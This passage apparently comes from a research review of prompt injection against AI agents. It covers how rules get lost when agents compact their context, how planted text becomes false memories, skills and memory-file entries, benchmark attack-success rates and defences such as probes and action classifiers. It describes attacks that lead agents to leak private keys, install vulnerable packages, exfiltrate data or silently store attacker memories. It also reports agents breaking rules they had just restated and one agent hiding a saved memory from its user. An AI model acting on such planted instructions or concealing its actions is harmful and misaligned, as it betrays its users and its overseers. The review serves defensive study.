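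Other researchers have tried restating rules, with mixed results. *Drift No More?* (2025) gives an example in which a small Llama model gradually departed from its constraints and returned to them after one reminder. In Zhu and Yuan's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro fully corrected 53% of its failures when the rule was restated. The other models had far fewer failures and fully corrected between 67% and 100% of them. Kruthof had models review the original brief at two checkpoints, which reduced violations in some models but not others.

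In the inbox experiment, restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. Errors in the compaction summary may explain why the number did not fall further. In the one session Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam, so a restated rule would have conflicted with a false account of what the user wanted.

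Repeating a rule's full wording may help more than just reminding the model that the rule exists. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports a modest advantage for the full text but calls it tentative. The text it tested also described a persona, not a safety rule. Repetition can also hurt performance. In Mittal's tests, adding a formatting rule and a reminder lowered models' scores on multiple-choice questions by about 6 to 10 points.

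Pinning protects a rule from compaction by storing its exact wording separately and putting it back into the context after every summary. In Chen's tests, this took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. In a separate test of three models, they still completed 99% of permitted requests, so pinning did not simply make them more cautious. Rules also did not decay when they were in a system message that the software preserved during compaction.

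To pin rules, a system must first identify them. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a list, which captured 90–95% of the rules. Adding the list to the summary raised compliance from about 54% to 93–96% on two-option questions that tested whether a model would follow the rules. The small model reads only what the user writes, so an instruction hidden in a document should not get onto the list. A system that pinned anything resembling a rule would also preserve an attacker's instructions. The same danger arises when an assistant saves planted text in its memory files.

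The list also has to stay up to date. Zhu and Yuan tested what happened when a user replaced a rule but the system kept restating the old one. The models followed the outdated rule in 74% of 35 cases, but in none after the system updated its list.

But if the system accepts updates from the conversation, an attacker can try to forge one. Chen found that a false notice in the operator's name raised violations of pinned rules from zero to 17% of 60 runs. Labelling the rules as impossible to override from within the conversation only reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that genuine changes need to come through a separate, trusted channel because a model can't reliably tell a real operator's message from an imitation.

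### Whether stronger models keep more rules

Salle and colleagues found some evidence that better models write better summaries. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 of the three rules against cheating from each summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. Opus 4.6 also scores much higher than GPT-5.4 on MRCR, a test of long-range recall. However, the models compacted their histories at different rates, and later summaries had lost more rules, so the averages may exaggerate the differences in skill.

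Chen also found that the model writing the summary made more difference than the one acting on it. Three different agents broke the rule in 7–13% of runs when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, and in 33–93% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them. GLM-5.1 itself broke the rule in 53% of runs when it worked from a DeepSeek summary. Each pairing had only 15 runs, but the gap is large. A company could therefore weaken a careful agent by using a cheaper model to summarise its history.

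Even the best recent models lose useful information in compaction. *CompAct-Bench* (November 2026) took tasks that agents had completed successfully, compacted the history partway through and tested whether 12 leading models could still finish. Claude Opus 5 did best with 68.5%, and the average was 56.7%. The benchmark measures task completion, not obedience to rules, so it may underestimate the loss of prohibitions, since summaries seem to favour information about the task.

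While the rules remain in the context, a model's capability is a poor predictor of how well it keeps following them. The most stable model in Gamage's study, Gemma 4 31B, is far smaller than Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters. In Zhu and Yuan's tests, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each failed only five fewer tests than their larger counterparts.

Excellent recall did not ensure that GPT-6 Astra obeyed an early instruction. In *SafeHarness*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) had the model control a simulated robot arm and told it not to touch a certain obstacle. It avoided the obstacle in only about 34% of runs. The rate rose to 91.9% when the team added tools outside the model's context that checked each planned movement against the obstacle's position. Some of the collisions must reflect the difficulty of steering an arm, but Xu and colleagues report that the agent would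 restate the rule and then break it, so forgetting is an unlikely cause.

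## Tests of instructions kept in stored memory

With persistent memory, a model relies much less on recall within its context window. When an assistant saves a note, software stores the text outside the model and puts it back into the context in a later session, so the delay can outlast any context window. Even a model with poor long-range recall can use the note, because it appears as a few lines alongside the user's new request. Rehberger's false facts in Gemini's memory worked this way.

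*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) lists five places where planted text can be stored: the current context window, long-term memory, a skill (a reusable procedure that an agent writes for itself), an ordinary file and a scheduled task. A scheduled task can run without the model, so it can cause harm without the model recalling anything at that point. The model's ability to find the text again matters directly only for the context window. For the other four, software largely determines k and r in the exposure formula, but the model still determines whether it saves the text and whether it later complies.

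### Writing, retrieving and using a false memory

Pulipaka and colleagues measured these steps separately in *Hidden in Memory*. They built 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory about the user. The false memories included 500 about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details and 200 about how an agent should act, such as where it should upload files. Every document contained planted text based on the same template, which an automated search had developed on other models. The assistant read each document to answer an ordinary question, and a judge model checked whether the assistant had saved the false memory.

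When assistants had their own memory tool, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false preferences and personal details, Kimi-K2.6 saved 95.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. In the agent-action set, the models saved 91.5%, 81.0% and 6.5%, respectively. A simpler attack from earlier research succeeded less than 5% of the time on the GPT models, so the high rates depend on the automated search.

The rates were mostly lower when a separate model decided what to save after each conversation, but they depended heavily on which model did this. Given the same conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved 24.3% of the false memories and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite saved 63.8%.

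The team then tested 400 of the false memories, 200 from each set, in new sessions that did not contain the document. Half of the users' later requests concerned the same subject as the false memory. A small model chose which stored memories the assistant would see. It retrieved 90–98% of the false memories when the request was related and 3–18% when it was not. When the memory was in the context and the request was related, agents carried out or attempted the attacker's action in 60% (Sonnet 4.6) to 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of tests.

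The abstract that Pulipaka and colleagues published with the machine-learning conference ICML gives that last range as a share of successful injections, but the paper's tables show that it covers only related requests for which the memory was also retrieved. It therefore leaves out every attack that failed because the assistant never saved the memory. As in the exposure formula, the end-to-end rate is the product of the stage rates, each measured among the cases that passed the previous stage. The table gives these rates for related requests, as percentages. The first four columns of figures cover agent actions, and the last gives the end-to-end rate for false preferences and personal details.

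| Model | Saved | Retrieved, if saved | Acted on, if retrieved | End to end, agent actions | End to end, preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 63.0 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0 | 98.7 | 83.3 | 65.0 | 58.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0 | 100 | 100 | 3.0 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 60.0 | 73.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.0 | 97.6 | 81.5 | 66.0 | 69.0 |

When the later request was unrelated, end-to-end success was at most 5% for agent actions and 1% for preferences. Each rate starts from 100 attempts, and Sonnet 4.6's two perfect scores are based on just three memories. The two GPT models also saved memories less often in the end-to-end analysis than in the main results, where GPT-5.4 saved 97.0% of the agent-action memories. End-to-end rates for the attack in the main results could therefore be somewhat higher.

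The team also tried the attack on public websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. All of these attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so the result shows that they transfer to real products but doesn't show how often a new attack would succeed.

### When software retrieves every memory

Some assistants skip the selection step and put every stored memory into the context. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested this arrangement, which shows the effect of improving retrieval without changing the model.

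For related requests, retrieval was already nearly complete, so putting every memory in the context changed the success rate for agent actions by no more than five percentage points. For unrelated requests, the small model had retrieved 55 of the 314 false memories that the five assistants had saved, and agents acted on 13 of them. With all 314 in the context, agents acted on 39. Retrieval rose almost sixfold but successful attacks rose only threefold, because the share of retrieved memories that agents acted on fell from 24% to 12%.

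The additional memories were easier to ignore because they were less relevant to the request, not because the agents had become more resistant. If better recall in a long context also mainly retrieves marginally relevant text, exposure should rise, but by less than the formula predicts when compliance is held fixed.

Retrieving memories by similarity can fail to filter out irrelevant ones. In a store of 40 to 60 memories, a search for the five most similar to the request returned the false agent-action memory at least 98% of the time, even when the request was unrelated to it.

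### What protected Claude Sonnet 4.6

Across all versions of the attack, Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 false memories in the agent-action set. In 61% of the cases where it saved nothing, it explicitly refused, so it had noticed the planted text in most of them. The other models explicitly refused in 2–15% of the cases where they saved nothing.

Greater general ability doesn't explain the result well either, since the same model saved most of the false preferences. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5.4 but hardly safer at this stage. A better explanation would be safety training that targets dangerous actions more than unusual preferences.

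But the software around the model mattered at least as much. Pulipaka and colleagues ran three models in imitations of each company's setup, including the system prompt, memory tool and format of uploaded documents. The table shows the percentage of false memories saved in a mixed set of 100.

| Model | GPT-style setup | Claude-style setup | Gemini-style setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97 | 3 | 1 |
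| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 36 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 46 | 80 |

GPT-5.5 went from saving almost everything to saving almost nothing, although neither the model nor its ability to recall text had changed. The experiment does not show which part of the setup was responsible, and the planted text may have suited one company's memory tool better than another's. Some of Sonnet 4.6's resistance seems to come from the model itself, because in the GPT-style setup it saved 56% of the agent-action memories, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

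Labelling the document as untrusted also had a large effect on some models. With the label, GPT-5.5 saved 4.6% of the false preferences, down from 99.8%, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still saved 78.8%. The planted text was as easy to find with the label as without it, so the label probably worked by changing how much authority the model gave the text.

The models also differed much more in how often a false preference influenced them than in how often it was retrieved. For related requests, retrieval ranged from 90% to 95% across six models. Once the memory was in the context, it influenced 42% of GPT-5.4's conversations and 85% of DeepSeek V4-Pro's. This fits the view that perceived authority determines whether a model follows an instruction.

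### Planted text in an agent's files

Coding agents often keep their memory in plain text files. Anthropic's Claude Code loads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and OpenAI's Codex loads one named AGENTS.md. These files can refer the agent to other files, such as lists of preferences. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested four models in these two systems.

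Gadgil and colleagues report that outside content rarely got an agent to overwrite its own memory files. This seems to conflict with the high writing rates in *Hidden in Memory*, but it comes from an initial exploration for which they give no success rate. Outside content may also be less likely to change an agent's instruction files than to trigger a chat assistant's tool for saving facts about the user. The simple attack in *Hidden in Memory* also mostly failed on the GPT models, where the high rates came from the automated search, so a determined attacker might do better than this exploration suggests.

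The main experiments began with the planted text already in the files. One instruction to the agent was to add code that exposed the user's private key, another was to install an outdated package with known vulnerabilities, and a third was to recommend a particular credit card. The user then asked for ordinary help with programming or spending. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks in ten trials.

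| Model | Private key | Outdated package | Credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 100 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

The stronger model was safer on average in the Claude pair and less safe in the GPT pair, so capability alone again predicts little. Each instruction was in a different file, so the columns do not show which goal is easiest for an attacker. GPT-5.2's zero for the outdated package is misleading because the model accepted the instruction as legitimate but left the installation to the user. In one example, it also copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, a more trusted file.

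Gadgil and colleagues then gave the agent an unrelated task in a new session, followed by another task that could trigger the same attack. The private-key attack's success rate against Haiku 4.5 rose from 60% to 100%, apparently because the harmful code left in the project by the first session made the instruction look like normal practice.

Opus 4.7 never exposed the key, but the instruction was still in the file at the end of all ten sequences. It identified the credit-card rule as a likely injection but, in the example given, offered to delete it rather than deleting it. That rule remained in the file nine times out of ten. Asking before editing a user's files is reasonable, but it leaves the text in place for a later session, perhaps with a weaker model.

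Models can also be less likely to follow a subtle malicious instruction after encountering an obvious one. Opus 4.7 installed the outdated package in 70% of trials when the credit-card instruction had come first, but in none when the private-key instruction had. For GPT-5.5, the rate fell from 30% to zero. The researchers suggest that the plainly malicious private-key instruction led the models to treat other planted text as suspicious.

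In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) planted memory files that encouraged insecure code and ran 36 programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and two open models in OpenCode. Some agents identified the file as an attack but still wrote vulnerable code. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages to the developer, while OpenCode mentioned it almost only in its reasoning.

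Users may not learn that an assistant has saved anything. In a demonstration from *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), a user asked an OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.4 to summarise four unread emails. One was from an attacker posing as the user. The agent saved a false memory from that email and left it out of the summary.

### Conversation history compared with stored text

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether storage changes an attack's chance of success, using seven models and 1,896 test cases in a simulated environment. The study kept the attack the same but varied whether the planted text was in the conversation, a memory or a skill, where it stayed until the user's next request triggered it. The table shows average success rates in percent, with an immediate version of each attack for comparison.

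| Planted text | Immediate | Conversation | Memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 8.8 | 27.0 | 32.4 | 39.2 |
| Instruction to ask the user for a missing detail first | 0.5 | 25.7 | 31.5 | 39.0 |
| False information | 14.1 | 68.9 | 40.7 | 58.8 |

On average, instructions worked best as skills and false information worked best in the conversation, but results differed widely between models. GPT-5.4 never followed a plain instruction when it stayed in the conversation, but followed it in 35.2% of cases when the text had gone through memory. The instruction was only one request back, so GPT-5.4 could almost certainly recall it. Saving the text may have removed the signs that it came from an outsider. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern, following the instruction in 74.1% of cases from the conversation and 21.6% from memory, so storage does not always help the attacker.

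Li and colleagues also lengthened the delay to 20 interactions for attacks that used false information, apparently with one model. The attacks' success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when the false information was in the conversation, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% when it was in a skill. This is the most suggestive result about recall, because if the model was losing track of older text, better recall would make a long conversation almost as dangerous as a skill. But the researchers did not test whether the model could still report the false information. It may have remembered it but given more weight to newer text.

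*Trojan Hippo* found no such decline. Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) sent an assistant an email containing an instruction to send the user's private information to the attacker when the user later discussed a sensitive subject such as health or tax. Up to 100 harmless sessions separated the email from that discussion. One of the memory designs tested kept the whole history in the context window. The others kept a list of notes, a set of facts extracted by another model, or a searchable index of past conversations.

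After 100 sessions, the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro in 100% of cases with the full history and in 80–85% with the other designs. Against GPT-5-mini, it succeeded in 60% with the full history and in 15–85% with the others. Gemini could evidently recall and use a single planted instruction across the whole history, so better recall would do little to raise the success rate of an attack this simple.

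These rates are somewhat uncertain because each is based on 20 test cases. When the researchers shuffled the harmless sessions 20 times for the full-history design, the attack succeeded every time in 14 of the runs and much less often in the other six. The order of the sessions seems to have mattered more than their number. Piet and colleagues used an automated search to adapt the attack to each design, while Li and colleagues used fixed templates. This difference may help explain why only one of the studies found a decline.

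A stored instruction can also be triggered more than once. When the agent had saved something but the attack failed, Li and colleagues triggered it again in a new session. For instructions in Qwen3.5-Plus's memory, the success rate among saved cases rose from 41.0% after the first trigger to 85.6% after the second. For instructions in its skills, the rate barely changed, from 27.2% to 28.6%. Testing with a single trigger can therefore greatly understate the risk from a stored note over time.

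Software can prevent much of this by controlling what enters memory. In *Trojan Hippo*, blocking all memory writes in any session that had read email reduced the attack's success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0–5%, but the assistant could no longer remember useful details from legitimate emails. This defence does not require the model to recognise the attack, so it should work equally well for models with good and poor recall.

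None of these studies varied a model's long-context recall. Li and colleagues came closest by testing four Qwen3 models of different sizes, from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The largest was the most vulnerable to all three types of attack, though that may only be because it was better at carrying out instructions. General usefulness did not reliably predict vulnerability. Qwen3.5-Flash and Gemini 3 Flash completed almost the same share of users' tasks, 66.0% and 65.2%, but attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time against Qwen3.5-Flash and 55.6% against Gemini 3 Flash.

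## Comparisons across models and defences

In developers' own tests, the models with the best long-context scores mostly follow planted instructions less often than other models do. This suggests that poor recall is not the main protection against such instructions. However, only a handful of models have both kinds of score, and the tests measure how models treat text they encounter during a task, not text planted far back in a long context.

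### The Gray Swan benchmark

The best common measure is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. The attacks come from public competitions in which participants hid instructions in material an agent would read while coding, using tools or operating a computer through its screen. They tried to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *INFUSE* that an earlier competition produced over 8,000 successful attacks across 41 scenarios, including some against each of the 13 models.

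Gray Swan removes duplicates and keeps the attacks that worked on many of the target models. Participants tailor their attacks to the target models, which therefore tend to do worse on the finished benchmark. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic left out models that had been targets for this reason.

The September version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 6.5% against Fable 5. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without Anthropic's safeguards against injection, while other developers' public services may have had theirs switched on, so added safeguards probably don't explain Anthropic's lead.

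The July version had only 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, so its figures can't be mixed with September's. Anthropic reported 2.0% for Opus 5 in July, less than half the model's September figure.

The success rate over 15 attempts also depends on how the successes are spread across scenarios. In July, a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent and each had that chance, an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969^15). The reported figure was 20.0%, which suggests that the model was much more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others.

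In Anthropic's breakdown, only five of Fable 5.1's 7,124 runs succeeded. The gap between Fable 5.1's 1.0% and Opus 5's 4.8% is probably real, but the counts are too small to rank the models more finely.

### Recall and injection side by side

The table pairs scores on the GraphWalks search task at one million tokens with the July injection results. The Gray Swan column gives the attack success rate within 15 attempts. The last three columns come from Anthropic's other tests and give the percentage of single attempts that succeeded when the model reasoned before acting ("thinking"). The browser figure for Mythos Preview comes from VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, which reports on the earlier card for Opus 4.8. All the Claude figures are for models without added safeguards.

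| Model | GraphWalks search | Gray Swan, July | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 79.4 | 2.6 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 29.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 74.3 | – | – | – | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.1 | 5.5 | 7.03 | 7.14 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4 | 20.8 | – | – | – |

In the Gray Swan column, attacks succeeded less often as recall improved. Mythos 5 also did much better than Opus 4.8 on the coding and computer-use tests. The recall hypothesis predicts the opposite if the models differ only in recall, but they also differ in many other ways.

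The browser results are the exception. Mythos 5 scored five points higher than Mythos Preview on GraphWalks and followed five times as many injections. Both changes are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but most of the increase in injections followed must come from compliance. In the simple formula, exposure is proportional to recall, so raising recall from r to 1 multiplies exposure by 1/r. If Mythos Preview recalled the planted text only 74% of the time, as its GraphWalks score might suggest, perfect recall would raise its rate from 5.9% to about 8%, far short of Mythos 5's 29.7%. The planted text was also much easier to find than a GraphWalks answer, so the true effect of recall was probably smaller still.

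The success rate of injections against Opus 4.6 varied widely with the setting. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. These results come from older tests, so they don't belong in the table, but the model had one of the best MRCR scores of its time.

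The September card allows another, weaker comparison, between Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5. Fable 5.1 had the best ProgramBench score and the lowest Gray Swan rate, but of the other two, the model with the higher ProgramBench score also had the higher Gray Swan rate, so there is no steady trend. The ProgramBench scores are also too close together to show much about recall.

Within OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, the most capable variant, Sol, was the most resistant to prompt injection. In July, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. But Sol was hardly better than the older GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra would be the most informative case because of its near-perfect MRCR score, but OpenAI announced it too late for either card.

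### An attacker trained on the test scenarios

A fixed set of known attacks can make a model look safer than it is, so Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves by trial and error. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. This setup favours the attacker, because a real attacker would not normally know the exact target or get so many attempts.

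In September, this test appeared to contradict the Gray Swan benchmark. With thinking on, 9.26% of injection attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, the most capable of the three models tested, compared with 2.68% against Opus 5 and 0.3% against Sonnet 5.

This is because Fable 5.1 answered few of the requests itself. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has stricter safeguards. When a classifier flags a request as possibly involving dangerous cybersecurity or biology work, the service can pass it to an older model, which in this test was usually Opus 4.8. Anthropic's July tests did not include this fallback, so comparing the two cards shows its effect. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded with thinking on. For July, it uses Mythos 5 in place of Fable 5, since they are also the same underlying model.

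| Model | July, no fallback | September, with fallback | Requests answered by Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | – | 9.26 | 95 |
| Fable 5 (Mythos 5 in July) | 0.45 | 9.70 | 99 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56 | 2.68 | 57 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03 | – | – |

The injection success rate for Fable 5 rose more than twentyfold because a safeguard against misuse passed work to a more vulnerable model. The rate for Sonnet 5, which had no fallback, did not change.

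None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that went to Opus 4.8. At that rate, about 36 of the 369 would have succeeded, so luck does not explain the difference. But the classifier determined which requests stayed with Fable 5.1, and it may have routed the most dangerous ones to Opus 4.8. A fair comparison would give both models the same requests.

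Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, 86.87% against Fable 5, 56.87% against Fable 5.1 and 19.47% against Sonnet 5. Again, every success against Fable 5.1 came from a response by Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Opus 5 and Fable 5 also followed injections in their own responses.

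Changing the attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93% in the same 40 scenarios, although the model's recall was the same in both tests. Weak recall could explain the first result only if the better attack had made its text dozens of times easier to find, which is hard to believe when the model had just read the instruction. The first attacker must have failed mostly because the model rarely complied with its instructions, and the second attacker learned to overcome this.

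In the September browser test, the session switched to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 in about 16% of Fable 5.1's attempts, and these attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. The success rate was roughly 12% when the session switched and 0.9% when it did not. Most of the successes were against Opus 4.8, so the model with weaker recall was again more exposed. Opus 4.8 is the only one of these models with a published GraphWalks score in the first table, and its score is lower than that of Fable 5.1's predecessor.

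### Comparing 19 models in INFUSE

Tests by outside researchers show a less consistent pattern. Nguyen and colleagues at Vanderbilt University built 40 tasks, such as fixing errors and deploying software, and 56 attacks designed to make an agent do things like leak a password or install a backdoor. The agent could run one command per turn in an isolated computer environment, and it encountered the planted text in places such as files, file names and program output. Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without defences, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average.

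Among OpenAI's models, the attack success rate did not consistently rise or fall with age or size. The table gives two measures of attack success, one from a judge model that read the record of the run and one from a program that checked for concrete effects, such as a changed file. The last column shows how often the agent still completed the user's task, according to the judge. All figures are percentages.

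| Model | Attack success, judge | Attack success, program | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6 | 19.6 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4 | 5.6 | 63.3 |

GPT-5 was very good at the work, but it often mistook an injected instruction for a prerequisite of the job and carried it out along with the rest. This is a failure of judgement about authority. Without an attack, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 both completed 92.5% of tasks, but attacks succeeded less often on GPT-5.4. The size of the improvement is uncertain. The attack success rate fell by half according to the judge but by only about a quarter according to the program, and a comparison with human raters showed that the judge tends to miss successful attacks.

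GPT-5-Nano's rate may be low partly because the model is less capable. A model that completes fewer of the user's tasks may also complete fewer of the attacker's. It rarely avoided attacks by openly refusing, as no model in the study refused in more than 1.0% of runs.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared attack success with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. The correlation was −0.28, so exam scores account for only about 8% of the variation in attack success. With 16 models, a correlation this weak could easily arise by chance. The comparison leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the most capable models in the study. MMLU-Pro measures knowledge and reasoning, not recall from a long context.

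Larger models were not consistently safer either. The larger Llama and Gemma models were safer than the smaller ones, but Qwen2.5-32B followed more injections than Qwen2.5-14B (25.7% against 20.9%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the study, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so Nguyen and colleagues advise against treating the figure as evidence of robustness.

Models that took more steps on the tasks when no attack was present tended to have higher attack success, with a correlation of about 0.50. But within each model, longer runs were no more likely to end in a successful attack than shorter ones. This suggests that a longer session does not by itself make a model more vulnerable. Models that take many steps probably differ in some other way. For instance, they may explore more of the environment or follow up more of what they read.

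### Other differences between the models

Training against injection is the biggest problem with using these comparisons as evidence about recall. Anthropic calls preventing injection one of its highest priorities, so its newer models probably have both better recall and more of this training. If better recall raises exposure a little, a large drop in compliance from the training would hide the effect.

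Traits other than recall also change between models, and some of these changes have opposing effects. In Anthropic's behavioural tests, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, which should help protect it. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, which could help an attacker who poses as someone with authority. Neither change is evidence of how well the model finds text from earlier in its context.

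Results also depend on which models were used to develop the attacks. Gray Swan trained the first version of Shade on earlier Claude models, and Anthropic generated the September browser attacks by testing Opus 4.7. These attacks exploit those models' weaknesses, so a newer model may resist them just because its weaknesses are different, as the stronger version of Shade showed for Opus 5.

Rankings also change from test to test. In July, with thinking on, Sonnet 5 was the most robust of Anthropic's models in coding and browsing, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on the Gray Swan benchmark, at 5.9% against 5.5%. Thinking reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised them from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. Thinking is unlikely to improve recall in one setting and weaken it in the other, so recall probably doesn't explain these opposite effects.

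The software around the model can matter as much as the model. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with the same model and task. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. Models don't act the same way every time, so some of the others would probably have failed if rerun in the original software too, but the drop is large.

Developers also publish too little to fill the gaps. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known injection attacks made through connectors, which link the model to outside services. The card reported a robustness score, which can't be compared directly with Anthropic's attack success rates. Only three models in the first table have both a GraphWalks score and a Gray Swan result, and one of those is from a different company than the other two.

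Even a much larger table of these results would not show the effect of delay, because the Gray Swan and INFUSE attacks are generally designed to take effect during the task in which the agent reads them. A model's low attack success rate in these tests may not carry over to instructions that wait for a trigger, since even a one-turn delay made injections much more successful in Szczepaniak and colleagues' experiment.

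### Defences that leave recall alone

Comparing defences is cleaner than comparing models, because the same model can face the same attacks with and without a defence. Anthropic's injection probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. The table shows the percentage of attack attempts that succeeded in the September coding tests, with thinking on.

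| Model | First attacker | With probes | Stronger attacker | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26 | 2.05 | 56.87 | 12.80 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70 | 2.42 | 86.87 | 34.09 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68 | 0.39 | 90.93 | 18.21 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 19.47 | 15.76 |

The probes stopped nearly four fifths of the attempts by each attacker that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1. They helped Sonnet 5 much less against the stronger attacker, possibly because Sonnet 5 already resisted the more obvious injections and the ones that got past it were also hard for the probes to detect.

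The probes help less against a persistent attacker. The stronger version of Shade succeeded at least once in 38 of 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 without probes and in 36 with them. An attacker who can try 200 times would usually get through either way, although so many attempts would be easier to notice.

Anthropic's auto mode adds a second classifier, which blocks potentially dangerous actions after the model has chosen them. In the July browser test, this combination reduced the attack success rate from 29.7% to zero for Mythos 5 and from 31.5% to 0.08% for Opus 4.8. In September, it stopped all 29 attempts that had worked on Fable 5.1. Only one attack in the whole test succeeded against the combination, on Fable 5 after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

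The second classifier, which checks actions, seems especially relevant to delayed instructions because it runs when the model tries to do what the attacker wanted, however long ago it read the instruction. A probe examines planted text when it arrives, perhaps hours before the trigger, and if it misses the text, the instruction remains in the context. This argument is based on the classifier's design, since the browser test did not include a delay.

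In older results from Anthropic, the quality of such safeguards mattered much more than differences between the models. In tests of its Chrome extension, an attacker that combined known techniques succeeded against Opus 4.5 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the first set and 1.4% with an improved set. Across all four models tested, success rates ranged from 8.0% to 13.8% without safeguards and from 1.4% to 2.4% with the improved set.

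Nguyen and colleagues compared simpler defences on five models. They used 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, so the starting rate was much higher than in the full study.

| Defence | Average attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2 |
| Explicit instructions not to follow injected orders | 14.3 |
| Labels that mark where each piece of text came from | 25.7 |
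| Paraphrasing the text before the model reads it | 41.9 |
| Qwen Guard, a safety classifier | 43.8 |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 44.0 |

The two best defences left the planted text in the context word for word. The agent could recall it as easily as before but was less likely to act on it. Paraphrasing, the one method that altered the text, was much less effective and made two of the five models slightly more vulnerable. These results agree with *Hidden in Memory*, where marking a document as untrusted sharply reduced the false preferences that GPT-5.5 saved.

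The two safety classifiers did poorly, probably because their purpose is to recognize harmful conversations. An instruction to install a package or edit a settings file can look ordinary in a software project. Such filters also have more difficulty with long inputs, as Liu and colleagues found when they tested PromptLocate on full research papers. A filter that works on a short message may fail on the long inputs where delayed instructions are hardest for people to see.

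### Whether lower exposure costs recall

These defences are good evidence that a model can resist planted instructions without losing track of them, and so that the tradeoff between recall and exposure is not inherent. Auto mode took Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero in the browser test without changing the model. Warnings and labels worked while leaving the text fully readable. The comparison between models also supports this, since Mythos 5 had better recall than Opus 4.8 and followed fewer injections in all four July tests.

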